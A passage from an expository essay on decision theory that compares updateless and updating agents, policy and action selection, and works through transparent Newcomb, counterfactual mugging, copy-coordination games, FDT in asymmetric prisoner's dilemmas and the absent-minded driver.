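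Introducing the programme whatever the study finds has an expected effect of zero for every t, so ex ante it is no worse than never introducing it. Suppose the study will reveal which case holds, and the official uses the worst prior after each result. After bad news the worst prior has t = 3, for a loss of 3, and after good news it has t = 1, for a gain of 1. The average is a loss of 1, so the official would rather never introduce the programme. This average is lower than the expected effect under any single prior because it combines different priors for different results.

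Lim and Park find the same trouble with rules that statisticians choose for their worst-case guarantees. A regulator may publish a rule for approving drugs, receive the trial data, and then want to reject a drug that meets every condition. This doesn't happen with a single prior. Lim and Park say the agreement then holds for any decision problem, but they count only problems in which the state of the world alone fixes the chance of each set of data, and the payoff depends only on that state and the action taken. This means nothing in the world can respond to the decision rule itself. Huntley and Troffaes make a similar assumption, which they call act-state independence, and leave it to others to study what happens without it.

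### Three conditions

That leaves three conditions to check before treating policy selection as a mere change of bookkeeping:

1. The chance of an observation does not depend on the policy.
2. What follows an observation x depends only on π(x), and not on what the agent would have done after some other observation.
3. No observation occurs twice in one run of the problem.

The third condition is easy to miss because it is built into the sum, where each observation has one term and each possible run of events belongs to exactly one term. The absent-minded driver problem violates this condition because the driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed the first.

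If the agent acts several times, its observation at each decision is its whole history up to that point. Its earlier actions can then affect its later observations, as when an agent checks for smoke and sees some. This doesn't break the agreement, because the first condition excludes only an influence of the policy that bypasses the actions already taken, and the second allows for what the agent will do later. An agent that forgets nothing meets the third condition, because each of its histories is longer than the one before. Poole and Mackworth require the agents in their algorithms to forget nothing.

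Violations of the first two conditions usually involve someone who predicts the agent, or something else that correlates with how it decides. A violation means the proof no longer guarantees that the two methods choose the same act, but they still may.

### When the policy changes what the agent sees

If we make both boxes in Newcomb's problem transparent, the agent can see whether the large box holds $1,000,000 before it chooses. There are now two possible observations, "full" and "empty". In one version, the predictor fills the box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. Suppose she is right 99% of the time, as before. The four policies come out as follows:

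| On "full" | On "empty" | Chance of a full box | Expected utility ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | two boxes | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| one box | one box | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| two boxes | two boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| two boxes | one box | 0.01 | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. An agent that updates on what it sees and then ranks actions takes both boxes either way, which is the policy in the third row. If the large box is full, taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking only the large one is worth $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both is worth $1,000 and taking only the large one is worth nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes here, even though EDT recommends one box when the large box is opaque. In *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, EDT likewise normally recommends both boxes to an agent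 that meets the choice in isolation.

The updating agent is right that, given a full box, taking the second box adds $1,000. The proof fails at the step that replaces P(x | π) with P(x). A policy of taking both boxes on "full" raises the payoff in that term by $1,000 but lowers the term's weight from 0.99 to 0.01. An agent that has already conditioned on "full" gives the term a weight of 1 under either policy.

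An agent that ranks actions without updating does as well here as one that ranks policies. On seeing a full box, it values "I output 'one box' on seeing a full box" at $990,000 or slightly more and "I output 'two boxes' on seeing a full box" at no more than $11,000, whatever it expects to do on "empty", so it takes one box. On seeing an empty box, it takes both, because doing so adds either $10 or $990 to its ex ante expectation, depending on what it would do on "full". Together, these two choices form the best policy.

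### When an action pays off after a different observation

Counterfactual mugging, the problem that gave a TDT agent and a UDT1 agent different answers earlier, leaves the first condition intact and violates the second. In the original version, which Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, introduced, Omega asks for the $100 on tails and gives the $10,000 on heads, to an agent that would have paid. (Wei Dai swapped the two sides of the coin and counted the $100 that the agent starts with, so the earlier totals were $100 higher.)

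Nesov also rules out some easy reasons to pay. The agent first hears of the deal after the toss, so it can't have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, which would have made paying $100 the cheaper option. It will never meet Omega again, so it can't be paying to build a reputation. Nesov also stipulates that, if every possible result of a coin toss happens in some branch of the universe, this coin lands tails in almost all of them.

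The coin lands heads half the time whatever the agent's policy is, so the policy doesn't affect the chance of either observation. It does affect what follows them:

EU(π) = 0.5 × E[U | tails, π(tails)] + 0.5 × E[U | heads, π(tails)]

The action on tails appears in both terms of the sum, which is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 for a policy of paying and $0 for a policy of refusing. Updating on tails removes the $10,000 term.

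Crossing the two option sets with updating and not updating gives four kinds of agent:

| | Updates on "tails" | Does not update |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks actions | pay −$100, refuse $0: **refuses** | pay +$4,950, refuse $0: **pays** |
| Ranks policies | pay −$100, refuse $0: **refuses** | pay +$4,950, refuse $0: **pays** |

The two rows are identical because the agent has a choice only on tails. An agent that conditions on tails before ranking policies leaves the heads case out of every policy's value, so the result depends on the updating rather than on whether the agent ranks policies or actions.

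The right-hand column also depends on which counterfactual the agent uses. When the agent supposes that it would pay, it must also suppose that Omega predicted this, as it does if it conditions on its output or uses a logical counterfactual. An agent that intervened only on the physical act of handing over the money would hold the prediction fixed. Under its prior, paying would then be worth $50 less than refusing, so it would refuse even without updating on anything.

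The size of the prize also matters. If Omega offered only $50 on heads, a policy of paying would have an expected value of −$25, and all four agents would refuse, even though the problem would still violate the second condition.

A commenter on Nesov's post proposed No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so an updateless agent pays only if p is below about 0.33. (Another commenter got 9/29, or 0.31, by counting $100 as worth a tenth as much as $10,000.) Some commenters took No-mega as a reason not to commit to anything. Others replied that once Omega has appeared, the agent has no comparable reason to believe in No-mega. That reply may not hold for an agent that doesn't update, because its choice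 depends on how likely each of them was in its prior.

Whether the agent chooses among actions or among policies makes no difference in transparent Newcomb or counterfactual mugging. For an agent that doesn't update, the difference can matter only if the best action on one observation depends on what the agent does on another, as it does in Wei Dai's problem of copies that have to coordinate. Otherwise, choosing the best action for each observation separately produces the best policy.

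### Agents that act more than once

The problems so far involve a single decision. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study artificial agents that act, observe the result and act again. Most work on such agents treats agent and environment as separate, so that information about the agent reaches the environment only through its actions. *CDT=EDT=UDT* similarly represents every problem as a memoryless Cartesian environment, which is why it concludes that the three theories coincide. Everitt and colleagues instead place the agent inside its environment, where a hidden state, such as a prediction or an infection, can influence both what the agent does and what happens to it.

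They ask what an evidential agent should treat as evidence when it plans ahead, and give two answers. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e what the agent observes after it, which also carries some utility. A policy π maps histories to actions. The action-evidential value of taking a and then following π is:

V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) × (U(e) + V(next))

V(next) is the value, worked out in the same way, of the action that π picks once a and e have joined the history. The policy-evidential value adds the agent's future behaviour to the evidence:

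V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, *π from then on*) × (U(e) + V(next))

Everitt and colleagues describe the difference as one between "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". The two values are equal if only one decision remains.

Both versions have h behind the conditioning bar, so both update. The policy-evidential theory therefore combines policies with updating, as Formula C did. Everitt and colleagues also require a policy to be time-consistent, meaning that after every history the agent would still choose the action that the policy prescribes, so the agent can't always pick the policy with the highest value at the start. Without this requirement, an agent that disliked rain might adopt a policy of doing something wildly out of character whenever it rained, because having such a policy would be evidence that it won't rain. The requirement rules this policy out because, if it did rain, the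 agent would have no reason to follow it.

#### Looking into the box

Their version of Newcomb's problem with an optional look shows the requirement at work. The agent can look into the opaque box before choosing, and looking is free. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the main policies have these values in dollars:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
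| look, then one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| look, then two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| don't look, one-box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| don't look, two-box | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The first two rows contain the violation that transparent Newcomb relies on. An action-evidential agent that decides to look treats only that decision as evidence. The decision is uninformative about the contents, so the agent expects to find the money half the time. A policy-evidential agent also treats what it will do after looking as evidence, so if it will take one box, it expects to find the money 99% of the time.

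The policy-evidential agent sees that looking and then taking one box is worth $990,000, as much as not looking. But it can't adopt that policy, because once it has looked, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, and an agent that updates will take both. The policy-evidential agent can foresee this, so it avoids looking. In the ordinary case a free observation never lowers expected utility, yet this agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid one. An updateless agent with the same evidential counterfactual could look and then take one box.

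#### Seeing the doctor

The two evidential theories agree in that problem but disagree in sequential toxoplasmosis, which extends a problem much like the smoking lesion. Half of all agents have a parasite that makes them ill and also makes them fond of cats, so that 80% of infected agents pet a kitten when they meet one, compared with 20% of healthy agents. Petting is pleasant and harmless and is worth 1, while the illness is worth −10. An evidential agent that meets a kitten values petting it at −7 and not petting it at −2, because petting would be evidence of infection. A causal agent values them at −4 and −5, so it pets the kitten.

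In the sequential version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes the parasite. If it stays at home and is healthy, it will certainly meet a kitten. If it stays at home infected, it meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill. Both kinds of evidential agent know that they would leave a kitten alone, but they disagree over whether they can infer anything from this when deciding whether to see the doctor.

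The action-evidential agent conditions only on staying at home, which is no evidence about the parasite. It expects to fall ill without meeting a kitten with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 2/5, and to meet a kitten with probability 3/5. If it meets one and leaves it alone, the chance that it is infected drops to 1/21, for an expected cost of 10/21. Staying at home is therefore worth:

2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3

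The doctor costs 4, so the agent goes. The policy-evidential agent conditions from the start on being someone who would leave a kitten alone. This lowers the probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten to 10/31 and raises the probability of meeting one to 21/31. (The appendix once misprints the first figure as 20/31.) Staying at home is now worth:

10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.5

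That is higher than −4, so this agent stays at home. Its choice relies on what it would do in a situation that may never arise.

#### Why causal agents have only one version

Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT does not split in two in the same way, because the next observation has the same probability whether the agent intervenes on its next action or on all its future actions. An intervention cuts every arrow that leads into an action, so the action stops being evidence about the hidden state, and the agent's beliefs about that state depend only on its history. Interventions on later actions can then affect only later observations. The agent finds the probability of the next observation by summing over all the later ones, whose probabilities add up to 1 whatever the later actions are, so the future part of the policy doesn't affect the result.

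In Soares and Fallenstein's blackmail problem, a CDT agent that ranks policies refuses to pay, while an ordinary CDT agent pays. This is consistent with the result above because the interventions differ. Everitt and colleagues intervene on each action separately, and no causal path runs from the actions to the hidden state. Soares and Fallenstein intervene on the policy, which already exists when the researcher reads the agent's source code, so it can influence her prediction.

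Everitt and colleagues implemented all three theories and ran them on five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | two boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | don't sign, one box | don't sign, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with looking | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent, two boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
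| Sequential toxoplasmosis | doctor, don't pet | no doctor, don't pet | doctor, pet |

The contract in the second row costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs it if it can do so before the prediction. It values signing and then taking one box at $700,000, compared with $501,000 for refusing the contract and taking both boxes. The evidential agents expect $990,000 without the contract, so they have no reason to sign it. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its agents end up with. They accept neither theory as final, because the causal agent does badly in the Newcomb problems and the evidential agents do badly in the kitten problem.

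The two evidential columns differ only in the last row, and that difference depends on an idle action in the model. To condition on a policy, Everitt and colleagues keep only the histories in which every action matches it. An infected agent that meets no kitten has nothing left to decide, but the model still includes an idle second action, which matches the policy only half the time. Conditioning therefore discards half of the cases in which the agent is infected but meets no kitten, which makes infection look less likely. Without the idle action, the same calculation gives staying at home a value of about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent goes to the doctor too.

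*Conditioning on Conditionals* raises the underlying problem for an EDT agent that ranks actions without updating. The agent wants to condition on taking an action if it observes x, without conditioning on x itself, and it isn't obvious what this should mean. One reading is "either I don't observe x, or I take the action". An agent that never meets a kitten then counts as keeping to its policy, which produces the −5.1. Another reading treats leaving kittens alone as a disposition that a fifth of infected agents and four fifths of healthy ones have, whether or not they meet a kitten. On that reading the chance of infection is 0.2, staying at home is worth −2, and the agent can keep its money.

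## When copies of the agent see different things

Wei Dai's counterexample to UDT1 involves two copies of one agent that see different things, with no predictor or coin. The best action for each copy depends on what the other does.

### The number-assignment problem

Omega tells an agent that there are now two copies of it, numbered 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and has to choose "A" or "B" without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

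Most people quickly find an answer, which is for copy 1 to choose "A" and copy 2 to choose "B". Wei Dai asked whether the UDT1 formula gives this answer. Let S be the agent's decision procedure, so that S(1) is its output when it sees a 1. Copy 1 has to work out what would follow if S(1) were "A", do the same for "B", and return the output with the better result. Its payoff also depends on S(2), so it has to work out what S(1) = "A" implies about S(2).

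Suppose first that if copy 1 outputs "A", copy 2 must do so too. The copies are in symmetrical positions, so the same holds for "B". Copy 1 then expects the two outputs to match whichever letter it chooses, so it expects $0 either way and never considers the winning answer, in which the outputs differ.

Now suppose S(1) = "A" implies S(2) = "B". By symmetry, S(1) = "B" implies S(2) = "A", so copy 1 expects $10 from either output. It has no reason to prefer one over the other, so it might as well take "A". But copy 2 reasons the same way about its own number and also takes "A", so they both get nothing.

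A UDT1.1 agent puts its number aside at first and ranks the four mappings from numbers to options:

| On seeing 1 | On seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two mappings tie. If the agent breaks ties alphabetically, it picks "A on 1, B on 2". Copy 1 looks up its number in that mapping and returns "A". Copy 2 ranks the same four mappings, picks the same one, looks up its own number and returns "B".

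Updating makes no difference to this. When copy 1 conditions on having the number 1, it learns which copy it is, but it doesn't rule out the existence of copy 2, whose choice still affects the payoff. All four mappings keep their values. An agent that updates and then ranks policies therefore wins too:

| | Updates on its number | Does not update |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks actions | $0, by the symmetry argument | $0, by the symmetry argument |
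| Ranks policies | $10 each | $10 each |

Here the rows of the table differ and the columns agree, which is the reverse of counterfactual mugging. Wei Dai suspected that TDT, which updates and ranks actions, has the same bug, but wasn't sure.

The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* shows that the tie between the two good mappings is not essential, using an example in which one policy is best. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of the agent that saw the other side of the coin chooses differently. "Always take $20" is worth $20, "always take $10" is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so a UDT1.1 agent takes the $20.

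A UDT1 agent may take the $10, depending on its prior. Suppose the agent thinks its counterpart will say "$20" with probability q, regardless of what the agent says. Asking for $20 is worth $20 × q and asking for $10 is worth $10 × (1 − q), so the agent asks for $10 if q is below one third. If its counterpart has the same doubts, it also asks for $10, so each agent is right to doubt that the other will say "$20".

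### Same source code, same preferences

Every theory needs a way to break ties, and usually any way will do, but in the number-assignment problem both copies must break the tie in the same way. If each copy tossed its own coin to choose between the two good mappings, they would choose the same one only half the time and average $5 each. They would do equally well if they ignored their numbers and each tossed a coin between "A" and "B". A fixed rule, such as "take the first in the alphabet", does better if the agent applies it to mappings. In Wei Dai's argument, the UDT1 agent fails because both copies apply this rule to single outputs.

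One reader of Wei Dai's post said they solved the puzzle by noticing that A is the first letter and B the second, and trusting that a copy would notice this too. Wei Dai replied that the puzzle wasn't meant to be hard for people. The aim was to find an algorithm that solves this and every other decision problem it might face, and the puzzle shows a limit on what such an algorithm can get from logical correlations between its copies.

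McAllister asked what would happen if the players had different source code and Omega labelled them ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2. Exact copies store the two symbols in the same way, so any fixed sorting rule gives both copies the same order. Two different programs might sort them differently, though the problem would be easy if they could talk or read each other's code. Readers then disagreed about which suit comes first, and one found 4,090 web pages that list the suits from spades down to clubs and 2,950 that list them in the opposite order.

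Different preferences cause more trouble than different code. Wei Dai later gave this game as a harder version of the problem, with the first agent's payoff listed first:

| | Second agent plays C | Second agent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| First agent plays D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each agent ranks whole plans for the pair of them. Each agent's favourite is the plan that gives it 5, in which it plays D. Each carries out its part of its own favourite, so both play D and get 0. Wei Dai saw no principled way for them to settle on one of the two good outcomes, and took this as a bad sign for the larger hope that agents with different goals could reach a "good and fair" result just by taking their logical correlations into account. If that isn't enough for two copies who want the same thing, it probably isn't enough for strangers. Wei Dai suggested instead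 specifying a fair way to merge preferences first, and then working out how to get agents to join.

Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to LessWrong, has argued that shared preferences may be enough for agents to coordinate, even without shared code. The argument uses the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only its own. If all players have the same utility function, the plan that is best for everyone is an equilibrium, because any deviation that helped one player would help them all, and the plan would not have been best. So a player can work out the simplest such plan and follow its own part, provided that the others are rational enough to do the same. Slepnev had said for years that people couldn't use UDT in real life because it required detailed theorems about other people's minds, which this version doesn't need.

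It still requires the others to follow the plan. One reader pointed out that if the others have all settled on something else, a player who follows the best plan alone may do worse than one who goes along with them. Slepnev agreed that a player is at most *justified in assuming* that the others will follow the plan, and remained very unsure about the idea. Choosing the "simplest" plan also raises the same problem as the card suits, because players with different code may disagree about which plan is simplest.

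### Can the right beliefs rescue UDT1?

The symmetry argument considers only two views that copy 1 might take of copy 2: that their outputs always match, or that they always differ. McAllister noticed that nothing in UDT1 requires either. Copy 1 could instead hold a fixed opinion about copy 2 that doesn't depend on its own output. The subroutine M, Wei Dai's "mathematical intuition", supplies such opinions, and McAllister proposed these:

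| Copy | If it outputs | It expects the other to output | Total for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | $20 |
| 1 | B | B | $0 |
| 2 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | A | $20 |

Copy 1 compares $20 with $0 and outputs "A". Copy 2 compares $0 with $20 and outputs "B". They win, and the agent has ranked only single outputs.

Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had decided which outputs should win and then written an M that produces them. Anyone can do the same for any problem, and can just as easily write an M that makes the agent always choose the worst option.

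McAllister answered by looking for conditions on M that don't mention winning. The agent should be certain what would follow from each output, and it should get the utility it expects. It should also be right about the outputs it doesn't choose, so that if someone changed its output on one number, the history it had predicted for the new output would occur. McAllister went through every case and found that only two sets of beliefs meet these conditions, the ones in the table and their mirror image, with "A" and "B" swapped, and that an agent with either set wins.

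Both of Wei Dai's suppositions fail these tests. If copy 1 believes the outputs always match, it expects to get nothing, yet it gets $10 once copy 2 has accurate beliefs. If copy 1 believes the outputs always differ, it is wrong about what would happen if someone changed its output, because copy 2's output would not change.

This reply is better than the first, but it doesn't generalise well. The condition about changed outputs in effect holds the other copy's output fixed, so the beliefs that pass are those that put the copies in an equilibrium. In the number-assignment problem, every equilibrium without randomising pays the full $10. But in the wiki's coin example, the agents on each side of the coin could both be certain that their counterpart will say "$10", and they would meet all of McAllister's conditions while missing out on $20. McAllister was not optimistic that the conditions would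 work in general.

Nesov also objected to the demand for certainty. M has to be a general algorithm that works from a description of the world, and nobody can choose its output for a particular game. An agent can't tell for certain from the description of this game what the other copy will do. M might still give one possibility a slightly higher probability, and Nesov thought that this could be enough. It would be enough if both copies' estimates favored the same winning pair of outputs. For example, if copy 1 gives a 51% chance that copy 2 outputs "B", and copy 2 gives a 51% chance that copy 1 outputs "A", each has a strict preference and they win every time.

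So Wei Dai's argument shows that a UDT1 agent's success depends on beliefs that the theory doesn't supply, not that every UDT1 agent fails. Even McAllister's two acceptable sets of beliefs leave a tie, and whoever builds the agent would have to give both copies the same set. A UDT1.1 agent needs only a rule for breaking ties between mappings, not any particular beliefs about its copy.

### Slepnev's buttons

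Slepnev prefers to avoid M and work with proofs, because they make clear what each theory can and cannot do. In this setting, a UDT1 agent that observes x searches for theorems of the form "if all my instances that observe x take action a, the utility is u", then takes the action with the highest u. A UDT1.1 agent searches for theorems of the form "if all my instances use mapping π, the utility is u", then applies the best mapping to x.

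Two games show the difference. In both, Alice and Bob run the same procedure and sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons.

In one game, two copies of an agent win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both receive the same observation, so a UDT1 agent can prove that button 1 gives $100 and button 2 gives $200, and it presses button 2.

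In the other, the experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100. If neither does, they win nothing. A UDT1 agent with the instruction "press 1" looks for a proof that pressing 1 gives some particular utility, and can't find one. The utility depends on both players, and the other player may have had the other instruction, about which the supposition "everyone who is told 1 presses 1" settles nothing. A UDT1.1 agent has four mappings to consider:

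| Told 1 | Told 2 | Provable winnings for each player |
|---|---|---|
| press 1 | press 2 | $500 |
| press 2 | press 1 | $0 |
| press 1 | press 1 | none, since they depend on the instructions |
| press 2 | press 2 | none, since they depend on the instructions |

It can prove that the first mapping gives $500, so it obeys.

Slepnev's opponent in the discussion couldn't see why this game needs UDT1.1, since obeying looks better unless an agent thinks that its own obedience would make the other player's less likely. An agent that uses probabilities has no reason to disobey even then. Suppose the other player obeys with probability p if the agent obeys, and with probability q if it doesn't. Obeying is then worth $100 + $400 × p and disobeying is worth $100 × q, so disobeying is never better, and it is equally good only if p is 0 and q is 1. The obedience game therefore defeats UDT1 only when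 the agent has to prove an exact utility before it can act.

Slepnev and the opponent disagreed about what ranking policies is for. The opponent thought it selects an equilibrium. Copies of an agent can get stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for all of them, while an agent that ranks policies picks the best one. Slepnev thought it makes more equilibria reachable, and offered the button games as evidence. UDT1 reaches the better of the two equilibria in the $100/$200 game, but can't reach the only equilibrium in the obedience game.

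The opponent was not convinced that UDT1 handles the $100/$200 game either, suspecting that it succeeds only by assuming that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated. Whether UDT1 needs that assumption depends on what counts as an observation. If the rooms are indistinguishable, "my output on this observation" covers both players, so UDT1 needs no further assumption. If Alice knows that she is Alice, she and Bob have different observations, and a UDT1 agent needs a belief about how their outputs are related. It would then press button 1 if it thought the other player was more than two thirds likely to press button 1 regardless.

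Slepnev also denied that UDT1.1 only breaks ties. If both copies in the number-assignment problem preferred "A on 1, B on 2" to the reverse, there would be no tie, and a UDT1 agent still couldn't prove that its output leads to any particular utility.

The wiki's coin example partly supports both sides. If UDT1 reasons with probabilities, it can end up in either of two equilibria, worth $10 and $20, and ranking policies selects the better one. If it reasons with proofs, an agent that sees heads can't prove that either answer has a definite value, so ranking policies makes the $20 reachable. Slepnev conceded that the distinction might be less clear outside the proof-based setting, and that nobody could tell until someone formalised mathematical intuition.

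Neither view extends policy selection to separate agents. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes UDT1.1 as letting an agent "hunt stag with itself". The phrase comes from a game in which two hunters catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. An agent can coordinate with itself in this way because all its copies rank policies with the same prior, which two separate agents have no particular reason to share. If each commits to a policy before learning anything about the other, they still need a way to reach the same equilibrium.

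### Guards and inmates

The main formula for FDT ranks actions, as UDT1 does. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that this leads FDT agents into a bad outcome that they could easily have avoided. An agent that cannot randomise meets an exact clone of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. One of them, chosen at random, is the "guard" and the other is the "inmate", and each learns its own role. The guard gets 1 more than the inmate would in the same position. With the inmate's payoff first, the game is:

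| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

FDT agents cooperate in Yudkowsky and Soares's twin prisoner's dilemma. The twins there are in identical situations, so a single variable, the output of their shared decision function, controls what both of them do. With a guard and an inmate, each role has its own variable. The guard intervenes on "what FDT outputs for a guard", which leaves the inmate's choice unchanged. The guard therefore gets 2 more by defecting if the inmate cooperates, and 4 more if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons in the same way, so both defect and get −1 and 0. A policy of cooperating in either role would have given them 3 and 4.

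The extra point for the guard isn't needed for this. Labels that told the twins apart would be enough.

The twins' outputs may both depend on a deeper computation that they share. According to the post, this doesn't link their choices under FDT, because an FDT agent intervenes on its own output and not on the shared computation. The intervention cuts the arrows leading into that output, so it can't affect the shared computation or, through it, the other twin. An agent that knew it was about to play this game would therefore want to stop following FDT beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same criticism of CDT, which by its own standards an agent should replace at the first opportunity.

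The post sums up the trouble by saying that FDT updates on the assigned role and UDT doesn't. It also notes that the FDT paper is unclear on the point, since the paper's general definition of expected utility includes the observation and its formula for FDT doesn't condition on it. So for the sake of argument the post assumes that FDT is updateless and maintains that the problem remains. With these payoffs, though, it doesn't. Before the roles are known, the agent is equally likely to be the guard or the inmate, and its four policies are worth:

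| As guard | As inmate | Guard gets | Inmate gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| defect | cooperate | 6 | −5 | 0.5 |
| cooperate | defect | −4 | 5 | 0.5 |
| defect | defect | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

An updateless agent cares about the last column even after it learns that it is the guard. If it ranks actions and expects inmates to defect, cooperating as the guard is worth 0.5 and defecting is worth −0.5. If it expects inmates to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3.5 and defecting is worth 0.5. It cooperates either way, and so does the inmate. The argument for defecting is based only on the guard's own payoff, which makes sense only for an agent that has updated on being the guard.

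Ranking policies doesn't help an agent that has updated. The guard would choose the policy worth 6 in the "Guard gets" column and defect, and the inmate would choose the policy worth 5 and also defect. The result in this game therefore depends on whether the agent updates, not on whether its options are actions or policies. The same is true of counterfactual mugging, but not of the number-assignment problem.

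A harsher version of the game supports the post's conclusion. Suppose that a twin who cooperates alone loses 5 more, so that the inmate gets −10 or the guard gets −9. The two mixed policies are now worth −2 on average. An updateless agent that ranks actions and expects the other role to defect will defect too, because −0.5 is better than −2. If it ranks policies, it will choose to cooperate in both roles, which is worth 3.5, whatever it expects the other role to do.

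A reader called Menotim replied to the post by quoting a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies. The post's author accepted the correction and added a note that the argument applies to the formula in the paper and not necessarily to the preferred version. As the author understood it, the fix is to add a variable for the whole policy, upstream of FDT's output in each role, and intervene on that variable. The agent would then compare every combination of outputs by its updateless expected value. The author was a little disappointed that such an important feature was in a footnote. Slepnev had earlier called it mystifying that FDT dropped the idea behind UDT1.1 and went back to UDT1.

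*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* proposes much the same fix. Two ideal agents can cooperate in an asymmetric game if they are updateless about which side they are on and adopt the policy "if I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate". The game is symmetric before the agents know their sides, so each agent's choice of policy determines the other's.

But according to the post, real agents are unlikely to be in this position. No real agent can compute the ideal theory, and two agents will probably approximate it in slightly different ways, with different shortcuts or amounts of computing power. Their outputs are then separate variables even if the game is symmetric, and an intervention on one leaves the other unchanged, so both defect. The post therefore argues for a version of the theory in which agents condition on their outputs, since an agent can then treat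 its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. Ranking policies doesn't help an agent that intervenes in this case, because it can set only its own policy.

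## When the same observation occurs more than once

The proof that ranking policies agrees with ranking actions uses a sum with one term for each observation, so it doesn't cover an agent that can make the same observation twice in one run. Such an agent can't tell from what it sees which of its choices it is making. When a problem has only one possible observation, and it occurs only once, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action. If that observation can recur, a policy determines the choice at every occurrence, while an action may determine only the current one.

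### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. Leaving the highway at the second junction gets him home, which is worth 4. Leaving at the first takes him into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

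If he can't randomise, he has two policies: always exit, worth 0, and always continue, worth 1. Neither gets him home. If he can randomise, his policy is a probability p of continuing, and he makes a fresh draw at each junction:

EU(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each junction gives an expected utility of 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising in this way can beat every fixed rule only if the agent may meet the same observation twice in one run.

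Suppose at first that the driver can't randomise. He planned to continue at both junctions, so when he reaches one, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth 1, so he wants to exit. Yet his preferences haven't changed since he was in the bar, and he has learned nothing, because he already knew he would reach a junction. If he then reflects that he would also have exited at the first junction, he concludes that he must still be there and should continue. But if he would continue at both junctions, he could again be at either, which brings back the argument for exiting.

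Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Let α be the probability he gives to being at the first junction. If he continues with probability p from now on, he expects:

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at p = 0 if α is below 3/7. It matches the plan he made in the bar only if α = 1, that is, if he is certain he hasn't passed a junction yet.

### How likely is each junction?

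Philosophers disagree about how to form self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about where or when one is. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2015) reviews the usual test case, the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday and Tuesday, and erase her memory of each awakening. When she wakes, how likely should she think heads is? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because in a long series of experiments only a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

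Both methods also work for a driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3. A thirder weights each junction by the expected number of visits, which is 1 for the first junction and 2/3 for the second, so α = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. A halfer gives each complete trip its ordinary probability and splits it evenly between the junctions on that trip. A third of trips end at the first junction and the other two thirds reach both, so α = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

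| Probability of being at the first junction | Best chance of continuing from now on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 (halfer) | 5/12 |
| 3/5 (thirder) | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3/7 or less | 0 |

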